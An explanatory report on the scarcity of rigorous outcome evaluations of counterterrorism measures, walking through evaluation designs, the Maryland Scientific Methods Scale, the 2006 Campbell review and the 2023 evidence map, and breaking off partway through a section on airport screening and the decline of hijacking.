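# The scarcity of rigorous outcome evaluation in counterterrorism research

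## What a rigorous outcome evaluation is

Counterterrorism aims to prevent terrorist attacks, catch the people who plan them and limit the damage when prevention fails. It includes airport screening, intelligence, drone strikes, prison sentences, barriers around public squares and programmes to keep teenagers out of violent movements. Governments have spent heavily on it since 11 September 2001. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) cites a congressional estimate that US homeland security funding outside the Defense Department rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005. The review found only seven studies of whether such measures reduce terrorism that were at least moderately rigorous.

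Part of the difficulty is that the presence or absence of attacks doesn't show whether a measure works. A year without an attack may mean that the measure worked, or that nobody was planning an attack and the year would have been quiet anyway. An attack doesn't prove that the measure failed, since the measure may have stopped others.

An outcome evaluation estimates how much a measure changed the result it was meant to change, which in counterterrorism is usually the number of attacks or deaths. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the audit arm of the US Congress, uses the term more loosely for any assessment of whether a programme met its objectives, and reserves "impact evaluation" for studies that estimate what would have happened without the programme. This report uses "outcome evaluation" in the stricter sense, which is the one that matters for judging whether a measure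 works.

A process evaluation records how people ran a programme, such as how many officers attended the training and whether the money went where the law required, but doesn't measure the programme's effects. Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues (1998), in *Preventing Crime*, thought that perhaps most of the evaluations funded by the US federal government were of this kind. In counterterrorism, for a 2004 House subcommittee hearing on effective strategies against terrorism, GAO had the task of checking whether the national strategies stated a purpose, assessed risks, set goals and assigned responsibilities. A strategy could do all of this without preventing any terrorism, and Lum and colleagues objected that such an assessment never connects a programme with a measurable outcome.

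Official counts have a similar weakness. A 2025 comment from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives the example of a government that announces how many people it stopped from travelling to a foreign war but not how many got through. Expert opinion doesn't solve this problem, because an expert who has watched a quiet year has no more evidence than the official had. Polls are a reasonable way to measure whether people live with confidence, which is one aim of Britain's counterterrorism strategy. But they don't measure attacks, and Lum and colleagues excluded studies that merely asked people how effective they felt a programme was.

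### The counterfactual

Suppose a city council installs steel barriers around the main square after a lorry attack abroad, and over the next year nobody drives into the crowd. The purpose of an outcome evaluation is to determine whether the barriers worked.

The answer depends on two numbers. One is the number of attacks on the city in that year with the barriers in place, which is zero. The other is the number that the same city would have suffered in the same year without them. This second number is the counterfactual, and the effect of the barriers is the difference:

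effect = attacks with the barriers − attacks without the barriers

The effect of the barriers is minus one attack if a driver would have attacked the square once without them, and zero if nobody would have. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because the same year cannot happen both with and without the barriers. Researchers have to estimate it from what did happen, and the designs below differ in which observations they use.

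The city's own past is an obvious but poor stand-in for what would have happened without the measure. Lum and colleagues give the example of a treatment for post-traumatic stress in victims of terrorism. The patients' symptoms ease after treatment, but untreated people might have improved just as much over the same months. Counterterrorism measures are especially hard to judge this way because governments tend to act right after an attack or a cluster of attacks. An unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever anybody does (regression to the mean), so a measure that starts at the peak will look effective even if it does nothing.

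### Randomised trials, quasi-experiments and time series

Suppose eighty cities want barriers and the government can pay for forty. In a **randomised trial**, the government chooses the forty by lot. With enough cities, the two groups will be similar in size, policing and past attacks, and in things nobody measured. The forty cities without barriers therefore show roughly what would have happened in the other forty without them, and any difference in outcomes comes from luck or from the barriers. Statistical tests estimate how large a difference luck alone would produce.

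This holds only if the lottery alone decides who gets the barriers, cities do not drop out of the study, and the forty cities that lost the lottery do not buy barriers themselves. The *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale*, from What Works Growth, a British centre that grades evidence on local economic policy, lowers a trial's mark from 5 to 4 for one severe failure on these points and to 3 for two or more. In a trial on terrorism, attackers may also respond to the barriers by driving to an unprotected city. If three attacks move from one group to the other in this way, the trial shows a gap of six attacks between the groups, although the total for the country has not changed. Even a fair lottery cannot show whether the barriers work if attacks are so rare that both groups record none.

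A **quasi-experiment** also compares places or people with and without the measure, but chance did not decide which ones received it. The researcher therefore has to make the groups comparable, for example by matching each protected city with a similar unprotected one or by adjusting for known differences in a statistical model. A common method is difference-in-differences. Suppose cities that installed barriers had 12 attacks in the five years before installation and 5 in the five years after, a fall of 7, while cities without barriers went from 12 to 8 over the same period, a fall of 4. The estimated effect of the barriers is the difference between the two falls, or 3 fewer attacks. This estimate assumes that attacks in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the barriers.

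When that assumption fails, a measure can look either less or more effective than it is. Cities that expect trouble are the most likely to buy barriers, which makes barriers look useless or even harmful. People who volunteer for a programme to leave an extremist group may already be on their way out, which makes the programme look better than it is. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers have measured.

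Reviewers accept imperfect designs. *Police programmes that seek to increase community connectedness for reducing violent extremism* (Mazerolle, Eggins and colleagues, 2020) lists the quasi-experimental designs it counts as strong. These include designs with matched groups or statistical controls, and even those with an unmatched comparison group and no measurements from before the programme, provided that the comparison is plausible on its face. This is not a high standard, which matters when interpreting a review that reports almost no studies met it.

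An **interrupted time series** is a quasi-experiment that can do without a comparison group. The researcher takes a long run of observations, say the number of hijackings in each quarter, and asks whether its course changed when the measure began. In a simple version the model is

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + error

where Y(t) is the number of attacks in period t, T is the period in which the measure starts, and D(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The terms a and b describe the old level and trend. The term c is the sudden jump or drop at the start of the measure, and d is the change in slope afterwards. The counterfactual is the old line, a + b·t, carried forward past T.

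This design is better than a plain comparison of before and after because a long record shows whether attacks were already falling. But it requires that long record. Mazerolle and colleagues accepted a series without a control group only if it had at least 25 observations on each side of the change, which with quarterly figures means more than six years before and more than six years after. The design also assumes that nothing else changed the trend at the same time. A ceasefire, a new extradition treaty or a change in how officials record incidents can have the same effect on the figures, and frightened governments often introduce several measures together. Most of the findings that Lum and colleagues could use came from time series, so much of the older evidence has this weakness.

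### The Scientific Methods Scale

In 1997 a team at the University of Maryland led by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reported to the US Congress on which crime prevention programmes work. The team had more than 500 evaluations to sort, of very uneven quality, and it graded them from 1 to 5 on what people now call the Maryland Scale or the Scientific Methods Scale. The official summary by Sherman and colleagues defines the levels, which look like this when applied to the barriers:

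| Level | What the study needs | The barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A correlation between programme and outcome at one point in time | Cities with barriers have fewer attacks this year |
| 2 | A clear order in time, or a comparison group that nobody has shown to be comparable | Attacks fell after the city installed barriers |
| 3 | Two or more comparable units, one with the programme and one without | A city with barriers and a similar city without them, over the same years |
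| 4 | Many units with and without the programme, with controls for other factors or only minor differences | Forty cities of each kind, with adjustment for size and past attacks |
| 5 | Random assignment of comparable units | Forty cities of each kind, chosen by lot |

Each step up rules out more rival explanations. Sherman and colleagues name four: crime led to the programme rather than the reverse, an outside event caused the change, a chance event within the group caused it (such as the arrest of a few very active offenders), or the group was different from the start.

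A score of 3 is the usual threshold for "moderately rigorous". A study at this level needs some comparison that tests whether the outcome would have followed the same path anyway, and some attempt to deal with obvious differences between the groups. The Maryland team also gave time-series studies a 3. Studies that score 3 can still be misleading in many ways. For example, if a study compares only two cities, a single cell of plotters in either one can produce the whole difference.

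The threshold is not higher for practical reasons. Sherman and colleagues considered requiring two level 5 studies before calling a programme effective, but concluded that this would leave very little to say about crime prevention. They instead required two level 3 studies with statistical tests, supported by most of the other evidence. Lum and colleagues, who used a score of 3 as a general guide, wrote that they would have had nothing to report if they had insisted on randomised trials.

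The scale has critics, as Lum and colleagues acknowledge. It mostly grades internal validity, meaning whether the measure caused the change in the place studied. Sherman and colleagues admit that they had no standard way to judge whether a result would hold elsewhere. Some evaluation researchers reject the ranking altogether and would rather study how a programme works, for whom and in what setting. People also use different versions of the scale. A before-and-after comparison with no untreated group can reach level 2 in the original, but only level 1 in the adapted version on What Works Growth's *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*. A score of 3 can mean either a careful time series over twenty years or a rough comparison of two towns. The score is best used to filter out weak studies, and the remaining studies still need to be read.

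### Systematic reviews and the Campbell Collaboration

One study seldom settles a question, so much depends on how reviewers gather the studies. In an ordinary literature survey, the author discusses the works that seem important, and the reader cannot tell what the author missed or left out. In a systematic review, the reviewers search for all the studies on a question under rules they fix in advance, which state the databases, the search terms and the criteria a study must meet to be included. Wayne State University's *Performing systematic reviews* quotes the standard medical definition, in which the purpose of the explicit method is to minimise bias. Another team could repeat the search and should find much the same studies.

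The Campbell Collaboration is an international network that produces such reviews for social policy. According to Bryn Mawr College's *People Thinking*, a group of scholars founded it in Philadelphia in 2000 on the model of the Cochrane Collaboration, which does the same for health care. They named it after Donald T. Campbell, an American social scientist who imagined an "experimenting society" that tests its own policies. Campbell also co-wrote the textbook from which the Maryland team took its rules of evidence. The review by Lum and colleagues was a Campbell review, and the Collaboration approved its protocol beforehand.

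Sometimes reviewers do a full search and find no study that meets the criteria. The result, called an empty review, shows a gap in the research but leaves open whether the measure works.

### What to count

Because attacks are rare, researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, something measurable, such as an attitude, that stands in for the outcome of interest. Mazerolle and colleagues, for example, accepted changes in extremist attitudes and beliefs as well as in behaviour. To infer from a change in attitudes that a programme reduces violence, researchers need evidence that the programme changes the attitude and that the change in attitude reduces violence. A study of attitudes, however well designed, tests only the first. How indirect a measure can be is a matter of judgement. Lum and colleagues would have accepted public fear of terrorism as an outcome, but they excluded a study that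 used stock market prices to judge whether targeted assassinations worked, because they considered the connection to terrorism too indirect.

The range of attacks a researcher counts also matters because of displacement, in which attacks shift to other targets or methods when one kind becomes harder. If the would-be driver in the invented city takes a knife to the railway station instead, the barriers will look successful in a study that counts only vehicle attacks on the square. Counting all attacks in the country would catch the shift, but the effect of one set of barriers would be much harder to see among so many other attacks.

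The choice of outcome is hardest for programmes that work on people rather than targets. Many of these are called countering violent extremism (CVE) programmes, and they try to stop people from adopting or acting on violent ideologies, or help them leave those ideologies behind. Researchers sort them by whom they address. Primary prevention is for a whole population, such as every pupil in a school, almost none of whom would ever have become violent. Secondary prevention is for people who show some sign of risk, and tertiary prevention is for people already involved, including prisoners convicted of terrorist offences. Evaluators of school programmes nearly always have to measure attitudes instead of violence, while evaluators studying released prisoners can at least follow each person and count who reoffends.

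## Two counts of the evidence: the 2006 Campbell review and the 2023 evidence map

Two teams have tried to count the rigorous evaluations across a broad range of counterterrorism measures. Lum and colleagues found seven in 2006. Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, found seventy. The difference doesn't mean that the evidence grew tenfold, because the teams were looking for different things and most of the seventy studies didn't measure terrorism.

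### From 20,000 works to seven studies

Lum and colleagues began in 2003 with a general survey of writing on terrorism. They searched seventeen databases for articles that mentioned terrorism or political violence and found 14,006 after removing duplicates, the oldest from 1971. About 54% were published in 2001 and 2002. There was no similar surge in articles after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 or the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

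The team then read the abstracts of the articles from peer-reviewed sources and classed an article as "empirical" if it included any quantitative or qualitative analysis of terrorism data. Even by this very generous definition, only about 3% of the articles were empirical. Another 1% were case studies, and the remaining 96% were "thought pieces", in which an author discusses a theory or gives an opinion.

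Even the empirical articles mostly dealt with subjects other than counterterrorism. Of the 156 that the team could sort by subject, about a quarter dealt with victims and how people cope. Somewhat under a fifth dealt with the causes of terrorism, and a similar share with the media and public attitudes. Only one article (0.6%) covered law enforcement responses, a category that included both police work and airport security. Political responses such as war and diplomacy were the subject of 9.5% of the peer-reviewed literature but only three of the empirical articles (1.9%).

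To find evaluations, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "effectiveness", "intervention" and "program". They extended the search to December 2004, added government reports, websites and unpublished papers, and followed up the references in promising articles. They found 290 works with at least some hint of an evaluation. Of 6,415 books on terrorism, another 64 looked promising. These 354 works made up less than 2% of the more than 20,000 articles and books.

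The team narrowed the 354 works to 80 that it would read in full. It searched four university library systems for the 64 books and found only 38, of which just one, Paul Wilkinson's *Terrorism and the Liberal State* from 1977, contained some kind of evaluation. Of the 290 other works, 94 had abstracts that suggested at least a remote connection with an evaluation, and the team obtained 79 of these.

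Fifty-nine of the 80 did not test the effect of a counterterrorism measure. Some described how a programme worked in practice, some asserted that it was effective, and some were news articles quoting people who thought it was. Others reported surveys of how prepared people felt for another attack, or called for an evaluation. The remaining 21 made at least a minimal attempt to connect a measure with an outcome, even if only through a simple correlation. Ten of them reached about level 3 on the Scientific Methods Scale, which counted as moderately rigorous.

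Three of the ten were medical. One simulated a smallpox outbreak to compare mass and targeted vaccination, another tested a treatment for nerve agent poisoning on monkeys, and another assessed an antibody test for anthrax. Lum and colleagues removed them because a search built around the word "terrorism" finds only scattered pieces of the medical research on these subjects, and because the team lacked the expertise to interpret the results. This seems right, since the accuracy of an anthrax test has little to do with who might be spreading anthrax.

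The seven remaining studies were published between 1978 and 2003. Six were interrupted time series, and the seventh, William Landes's study of hijackings in the United States, used a related regression method. None was a randomised trial. Five of the seven relied on versions of Edward Mickolus's chronology of terrorist incidents. Three economists, Walter Enders, Todd Sandler and Jon Cauley, wrote or co-wrote four of them.

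The studies covered airport screening, the protection of embassies and diplomats, harsher punishment for hijackers, United Nations resolutions, and military retaliation by Israel and the United States. They also looked at the end of the Cold War and at which party governed Spain, neither of which is a counterterrorism measure in the ordinary sense. Their most recent data are from 2000, so the review contains no rigorous evidence about anything governments introduced in response to the attacks of September 2001, even though the surge in spending after those attacks prompted the review.

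### What "seven in 20,000" means

Hardly any of the 20,000 works set out to evaluate anything, so the headline figure is not a count of failed attempts to find out whether counterterrorism works. The articles included opinion columns, news reports, general bulletins and even advertisements. Essays on how to define terrorism and histories of the IRA also have purposes other than evaluation.

The total also depends heavily on the choice of search terms. To miss as little as possible, the team searched for words like "riots", "bombing" and "ethnic violence", and accepted whatever an author called terrorism, which in some articles meant domestic violence or child abuse. A narrower search could have found the same seven studies among 10,000 works, which would have doubled their share of the total.

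Timing also affected the counts, because more than half of the articles appeared within about two years, most of them presumably in reaction to the attacks of September 2001. Evaluations take longer than commentary, which people can write in a week, because they have to wait for data. Someone using quarterly figures to evaluate a measure introduced in January 2002 would have had only twelve observations by the time the search ended in December 2004, and would also have had to write and publish the study by then. The 20,000 articles therefore already included the surge of commentary before evaluators had a fair chance to produce more than the seven evaluations.

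It is more informative to count only the 21 works that tested an effect. Ten of these, almost half, were moderately rigorous. Without the five on medical or psychological treatment, the figure is seven out of sixteen. These numbers are small, and a few economists did much of the better work. Still, they suggest that the main problem was that almost nobody ran tests, rather than that the tests were bad.

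The review's strongest evidence of scarcity is its list of measures. Lum and colleagues listed 31 kinds of measure from the 94 works that seemed connected with an evaluation. The seven studies cover about six of these. About seven others are medical or psychological, such as vaccines, antidotes and trauma therapy, and have their own research literature. The review contains no moderately rigorous study of the remaining eighteen or so, which include arrests, prosecution strategies, assassinations, hostage negotiation, diplomacy, emergency preparedness, blast-resistant luggage, and social and economic programmes.

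A few of these, such as prosecution and assassination, did have weaker studies among the 21. But the finding is more reliable than the ratio because it doesn't depend on how many opinion columns the search picked up. The list is also incomplete, as the team suspected. It leaves out surveillance and the work of intelligence agencies, for example, which are a large part of what governments do against terrorism.

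The team may have missed some studies. They searched only for reports in English, a serious restriction for a subject on which people have also written in Spanish, Hebrew, Arabic, German and Italian. They had no access to classified reports, so governments may have had evaluations that outsiders could not find. Peer reviewers pointed out that the search terms did not include "separatist", "insurgents", "outcome" or "result", and that the team had not used an Australian criminology database.

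The 26 books and 15 other documents that the team never obtained probably matter less. None of the 38 books they did find contained a moderately rigorous study, and the review included seven of the 79 other documents. If the 15 missing documents were similar, they would have added one or two studies. The effects of the language restriction and of secrecy are much harder to estimate. But even if the true number of moderately rigorous studies was twenty or thirty instead of seven, most of the measures on the list could still have lacked a good study.

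### The pooled result

Lum and colleagues also tried to combine the results of the seven studies. A study usually reported several findings. For example, an author might estimate the short-run and long-run effects of metal detectors on hijackings and on attacks on embassies, which makes four findings. The seven studies contained 86.

For each finding, the team recorded the change in the number of events per period after the measure began. A negative number means fewer events and a positive number means more. The simple average of all 86 was an increase of 2.81 events. Since some findings are much more precise than others, the team also calculated a weighted mean of those that came with a standard error. The usual formula is

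weighted mean = Σ(wᵢ · yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

where yᵢ is the change in finding i, sᵢ is its standard error, and τ² is an estimate of how much the true effects vary from one finding to another. Precise findings have a small sᵢ and so get more weight. The term τ² stops a few very precise findings from dominating when the true effects differ. Meta-analysts call this a random-effects model.

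The weighted mean was an increase of 0.30 events (95% confidence interval −0.98 to 1.59). The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show that the measures, taken together, reduced or increased terrorism.

Lum and colleagues repeatedly warn, with good reason, that the pooled figure is only illustrative. It is not evidence that counterterrorism doesn't work.

The findings aren't in the same units. An "event" might be a hijacking, a threat that nobody carried out, or an attack in which people died. Five studies counted events per quarter, one per month and one per year. The calculation treats a drop of one attack per month the same as a drop of one per year, though the first is twelve times as large.

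Averaging can also cancel out real effects. After airports introduced screening, hijackings fell and some other kinds of attack rose, and the average of the two changes is close to zero. A government would want to know about both.

The team's statistical test confirms that the findings don't share one underlying effect. If the sixty findings with standard errors all estimated the same thing and differed only by chance, the test statistic, Q, should be close to 59. It was 840. By a standard calculation, (840 − 59)/840, about 93% of the variation between the findings is more than chance would explain. An average of the findings isn't the effect of any measure that a government could adopt.

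Finally, the evidence behind the 86 findings overlaps heavily. Five of the seven studies examined the airport screening of the early 1970s, and three examined the 1986 American air raid on Libya, mostly using the same chronology of attacks. If that chronology missed some attacks, the same error would affect many of the findings. The formula treats the findings as independent, which can make the confidence interval too narrow.

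Assuming that the findings are independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. If the sixty findings were equally precise and every pair had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of their average would be about 3.6 times as large as under independence (√(1 + 59 × 0.2)). The interval would then run from roughly −4.3 to 4.9 events. Nobody knows the true correlations, and negative ones would narrow the interval, so this is only an illustration.

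### The update planned for 2007

Lum and colleagues intended to start updating the review in January 2007. They hoped to include studies in other languages, add the missing search terms, and consider whether case studies of individual countries could help.

No update of the 2006 review seems to have appeared. The published version has "last updated 12 October 2009" on its cover, but that date refers to a minor change of wording. A database run by 3ie, an organisation that funds and catalogues impact evaluations, lists the work of Lum and colleagues under 2009, though the link leads to the 2006 review. The search for studies ended in 2004, so citing the finding as evidence from 2009 makes it look more recent than it is.

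The closest thing to a successor to the 2006 review is a planned systematic review of "deterrence-oriented" counterterrorism measures in OECD countries, which Esther Salama, Michael Wolfowicz and Badi Hasisi registered with the Campbell Collaboration in August 2024 (*Campbell title registrations to date*, 2024). It would cover fewer measures and fewer countries than the 2006 review.

### The 2023 map

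An evidence and gap map is a grid with measures in the rows and outcomes in the columns. The size of the bubble in a cell depends on the number of studies, and an empty cell means that the search found none. A map helps researchers decide what to study next, but it doesn't show whether the studies found that a measure worked.

Sydes and colleagues made such a map for measures that involve the police, the courts, prisons or community supervision such as probation. They searched for work published between 2002 and 2021 and found 63,763 unique records. They read the titles and abstracts of 35,912, using software that moved the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped when the software estimated that they had found 95% of the relevant records and further random batches of 30 contained no relevant records. Nobody read the other 27,851 abstracts, so the map may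 lack a few eligible studies.

After this stage 7,229 records were left, and the team could not locate 267 of them. Most of the rest had no quantitative data. The team lists 329 near misses that did have such data and were about terrorism or radicalisation. It rejected 209 of these because the research design was too weak, about three for every study included in the map. By 2021 many researchers were evidently analysing data on terrorism, unlike in the literature that Lum and colleagues searched, but many of them weren't using designs that could isolate the effect of a measure.

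The 2023 evidence map included 70 studies: two systematic reviews, both on police programmes against violent extremism; 16 randomised trials; and 52 quasi-experiments. Fifty-eight studies dealt with policing alone, three with the courts and three with prisons. None covered community supervision, although such programmes exist.

Part of this imbalance may come from the search. For policing, the team could use the Global Policing Database, a collection of studies already screened as quantitative evaluations of police work. They had no equivalent for courts and prisons and relied on general databases and websites, so they may have missed more studies there. However, a better search would be very unlikely to raise the count from three to fifty.

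The outcomes are the more important limitation. In *PROTOCOL*, their plan for the map, Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2022) expected to sort outcomes into three groups: signs of radicalisation, crime or reoffending, and everything else. They ended up with fifty outcomes in nine groups, and most of the map fell under what the plan had treated as "everything else".

Only 20 of the 70 studies had an outcome related to terrorism. Fourteen counted terrorist incidents and four counted deaths, so at most 18 did either. One looked at whether attacks had moved elsewhere, and two measured whether citizens were willing to report terrorism, which does not show whether terrorism fell. Five studies measured extremism or radicalisation.

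Eighteen of the others measured how well an investigation went, for example whether an interviewer could tell that a suspect was lying. Sixteen looked at organisations, including whether police departments had adopted homeland security initiatives. Measuring adoption is close to process evaluation, because the outcome is whether a department carried out the policy.

Some of the included studies have even less to do with preventing attacks. Havlickova studied how consumer behaviour changed when an armed soldier stood in front of the Louvre. Klick and Tabarrok used changes in the American terror alert level to estimate how police affect ordinary crime. These are reasonable questions, and the map accepted studies of any outcome. But anyone who quotes "70 rigorous studies" as the evidence on whether policing stops terrorism is including them.

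The word "strong" in the map's description of its 52 quasi-experiments refers to the type of design, and the accepted types include any study with multivariate controls, such as a multiple regression. A one-time survey of police chiefs that adjusted for department size would qualify. Sydes and colleagues did not assess the quality of the individual studies because there were too many, so the map can't be used to tell which of the 52, if any, are excellent.

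The map also has small inconsistencies, so its smaller counts are best treated as approximate. It reports 15 policing studies with a terrorism outcome but divides them into two randomised trials and 15 quasi-experiments, which makes 17. It also reports that no study measured reoffending by extremists, yet its list of included studies has a 2020 article by Hasisi and colleagues with "terrorist recidivism" in its title.

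The evidence comes mostly from places with little terrorism. Thirty-six studies were from North America, 15 from Europe, two from the Middle East and North Africa, two from Southern and Central Asia, and none from sub-Saharan Africa. Another 14 covered several countries or no particular one. According to figures in the 2022 plan by Sydes and colleagues, terrorism killed about 21,000 people a year between 2009 and 2019, most of them in the Middle East, Africa or South Asia. The search used only English terms, which probably explains some of the gap.

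### What the randomised trials tested

The sixteen randomised trials in the 2023 map look like major progress, since the 2006 review had none. Readers can filter the interactive map by research design, but the list of studies in the article by Sydes and colleagues doesn't label the randomised ones. Readers can still identify most of them with reasonable confidence from the titles and outcome counts.

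The largest group is experiments on interviewing. Seven of the trials measured how well an investigation went, and about as many of the listed studies are experiments on how to question suspects and informants. Some tested when an interviewer should reveal evidence to expose a lie. Others tested the Scharff technique, a friendly and indirect way of drawing out information, named after a German interrogator of the Second World War.

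Other studies tested messages to the public. Pearce and colleagues, for example, ran a survey experiment in Britain and Denmark on what influences whether people intend to follow the advice to "run, hide, tell" during a gun attack. Williams and colleagues tested whether a call centre's confidentiality disclaimer changed callers' willingness to disclose information related to terrorism. At least one study was a field trial with police, in which Langley and colleagues gave some officers a checklist to improve how they treated terrorist suspects.

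According to the map, two of the trials had a terrorism-related outcome. That outcome was most likely the public's willingness to report, because none of the titles suggests that a trial counted attacks.

These trials show that researchers can randomise parts of counterterrorism when the outcome is common and quick to observe. An interview ends within hours, and the researcher knows how much the subject revealed. Police have to interview suspects anyway, so the trials may also help them choose the most effective method. But how much an interview reveals is a surrogate outcome, and the trials don't test whether the extra information leads the police to plots they would otherwise have missed.

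### Why seven and seventy are not comparable

| | Lum and colleagues | Sydes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Anything meant to prevent, detect, manage or respond to terrorism | Measures involving police, courts, prisons or community supervision |
| Publication dates | Up to December 2004 | 2002 to 2021 |
| Works found | More than 20,000 | 63,763 |
| Outcomes accepted | Fairly direct ones, such as attacks or fear of terrorism | Any |
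| Time series without a comparison group | Accepted, with no minimum length | At least 25 observations before and 25 after |
| Studies included | 7 | 70, two of them reviews |
| Randomised trials | 0 | 16 |
| Studies that counted attacks or deaths | 7 | At most 18 |

The two collections have no evaluations in common, as much because of their scope as their dates. Sydes and colleagues excluded the passing of laws, as well as measures by the military, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries unless the police, courts or prisons were partners. Air raids, United Nations resolutions and stronger embassy walls made up much of what the seven older studies examined, and all would have been ineligible whatever the year.

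Sydes and colleagues say they left out the 2006 review because none of its studies fell within their dates. This isn't quite correct, since Barros published his study of the Basque separatist group ETA in 2003. It makes little difference, because the measure that study evaluated was having a socialist party in government, not an action by the police or courts.

The two reviews had different rules on design, which the totals don't show. Several of the older studies used quarterly data beginning in 1968, which gives only about 20 observations before American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The 2023 map requires 25 on each side of a change if there is no comparison group. Barros had only 33 yearly observations in total, too few to have 25 on each side. Some of the seven studies might still have qualified as regressions with controls, but quite possibly others would have been excluded.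 On outcomes, the map's rules were more permissive than the Campbell review's.

Seven studies in the literature up to 2004 counted attacks or deaths, compared with at most 18 in the two decades from 2002, and the later figure covers a narrower set of measures. There was probably some real growth, because the number rose even though the scope shrank. The growth was much less than tenfold, though, and its size can't be determined because the two counts used different rules. Nobody appears to have repeated the broad 2006 count for measures outside criminal justice, which include most of the military and intelligence work since 2001.

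Narrower searches still find very few outcome evaluations. *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children*, a Campbell review from December 2025, includes one eligible evaluation of effectiveness and 29 studies of how programmes were implemented.

Marchment, Clemmow and Gill (2025), in *PROTOCOL*, announced plans for another evidence map, covering barriers, bag checks, guards, cameras and similar protection for crowded places. They knew of no earlier map or systematic review of how these measures affect terrorist attacks in such places. Reviews of some of the measures exist, but they cover burglary, robbery and other ordinary crime.

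Governments recommend the measures anyway. Marchment and colleagues point out that Australia's strategy for crowded places suggests "installing barriers and gates" and New Zealand's suggests fences and electronic access control, but neither strategy provides evidence about which measures work best where. The Australian strategy also encourages owners of these places to evaluate their own security, but gives them no guidance on how to do it.

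The planned map would record displacement to another place, time, target or method, or to different attackers. It would also accept qualitative studies and simple before-and-after comparisons without a control group, which neither earlier team counted as rigorous. Its total could therefore be fairly large even if there are few rigorous evaluations. The results do not appear to be out yet.

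## Airport screening and the decline of hijacking

Airport screening is the best-studied measure in the 2006 Campbell review. It is also the measure whose effect looks most obvious in the raw figures. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, published in 1978, gives these totals for attempted and completed hijackings of airliners:

| | 1961–67 | 1968–72 | 1973–76 |
|---|---|---|---|
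| United States | 8 | 124 | 11 |
| Elsewhere | 19 | 174 | 56 |

Most American hijackers were not terrorists in the usual sense. Until 1972 they mainly wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. In 1969, 96% of them tried to get there. A new type of hijacker appeared in November 1971, when a man known as D. B. Cooper collected $200,000 in ransom and parachuted out of the plane. Seventeen others tried the same thing, and all failed.

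The government was slow to search passengers. Koerner (2013), in *The Skies Belong to Us*, describes how the airlines used their influence in Washington to block any measure that might inconvenience customers. From 1970 the major airlines screened only passengers who matched a profile of past hijackers, and armed air marshals rode on selected flights. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, list six major measures from this period:

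| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 1970 | Cuba makes hijacking a crime |
| January 1972 | US regulators order tighter screening, by any of several methods |
| August 1972 | Airlines must search passengers who fit the profile before they board |
| 5 January 1973 | US airports install metal detectors, and airlines must screen everyone |
| February 1973 | The United States and Cuba agree to return or prosecute hijackers |
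| 5 February 1973 | Local police must stand at every passenger checkpoint |

The effect of universal screening on hijacking is hard to isolate because screening came after five exceptionally bad years, and several other measures started at almost the same time. Five months into universal screening, Time's *American Notes* said "it is hard to argue with success", reporting that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner since it began.

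### How many hijackings did screening prevent?

Landes assumed that potential hijackers weigh the likely gains against the risks. He related the number of American hijackings in each quarter to the probability of capture, the probability of prison after capture and the length of sentences, controlling for factors such as the number of flights and unemployment. In about half the quarters nobody hijacked a plane, so those quarters provided no direct evidence of how likely a hijacker was to be caught. Landes filled these gaps with predictions from a second regression.

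To estimate the counterfactual, he fitted the model to data up to the end of 1972 and used it to forecast the period from 1973 to the third quarter of 1976. The forecast assumed that there was no universal screening and that the probability of capture stayed at its 1972 level. It gave 41 to 60 hijackings on top of the 11 that took place. (His conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, which Dugan and colleagues repeat.)

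If something else also reduced hijacking after 1972 and the model omits it, this estimate counts its effect as an effect of screening or of the higher risk of capture.

Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway by adding the number of foreign hijackings to the model, on the assumption that a worldwide fad would show up there too. The results for capture hardly changed. According to the model, halving the fad between 1968 and 1972 would have prevented 19 to 23 American hijackings, while raising the probability of capture from 0.45 to 0.8 would have prevented 68 to 78. He also found that the American risks of capture and punishment did not "explain" foreign hijackings, which they might have done if their relationship with American hijackings were a coincidence of timing.

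A cruder check uses only the totals in the first table. Hijackings outside the United States fell to 32% of their earlier number. If American hijackings had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about 40 after 1972 instead of 11, which suggests that something specific to the United States prevented about 29. This estimate is well below Landes's range, but it may be too low because other countries were also introducing metal detectors, which would have reduced the foreign total.

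Landes also estimated that universal screening added about $194 million to security spending over the period, in 1974 dollars, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented. The higher figure applies if the agreement with Cuba caused all of the increase in the risk of capture. Neither figure includes the time passengers spent in queues. On these estimates, the programme was worth its cost only if being hijacked was at least as bad for the average passenger as losing between $77,000 and $219,000.

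### The intervention model

The other four studies of screening used Mickolus's chronology of transnational terrorism, meaning incidents that involve more than one country. Later versions of the chronology are known as ITERATE. *Intervention Policy Analysis of Skyjackings and Other Terrorist Incidents* (Cauley and Im, 1988) used monthly figures from 1968 to 1979. Enders and Sandler used quarterly figures in two papers with Cauley and in later ones on their own.

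Their basic method is a form of interrupted time series called an intervention model. Attacks tend to come in waves, so a quarter with many hijackings is likely to follow another one. The model allows for this by making the number of attacks depend on its own past values as well as on the policy. With one past value, or lag, it is

Y(t) = a + b·Y(t − 1) + c·z(t) + error

where Y(t) is the number of attacks in quarter t, and z(t) is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. The term b measures persistence, or how much of a rise or fall in one quarter carries over into the next. The term c is the immediate effect of the policy.

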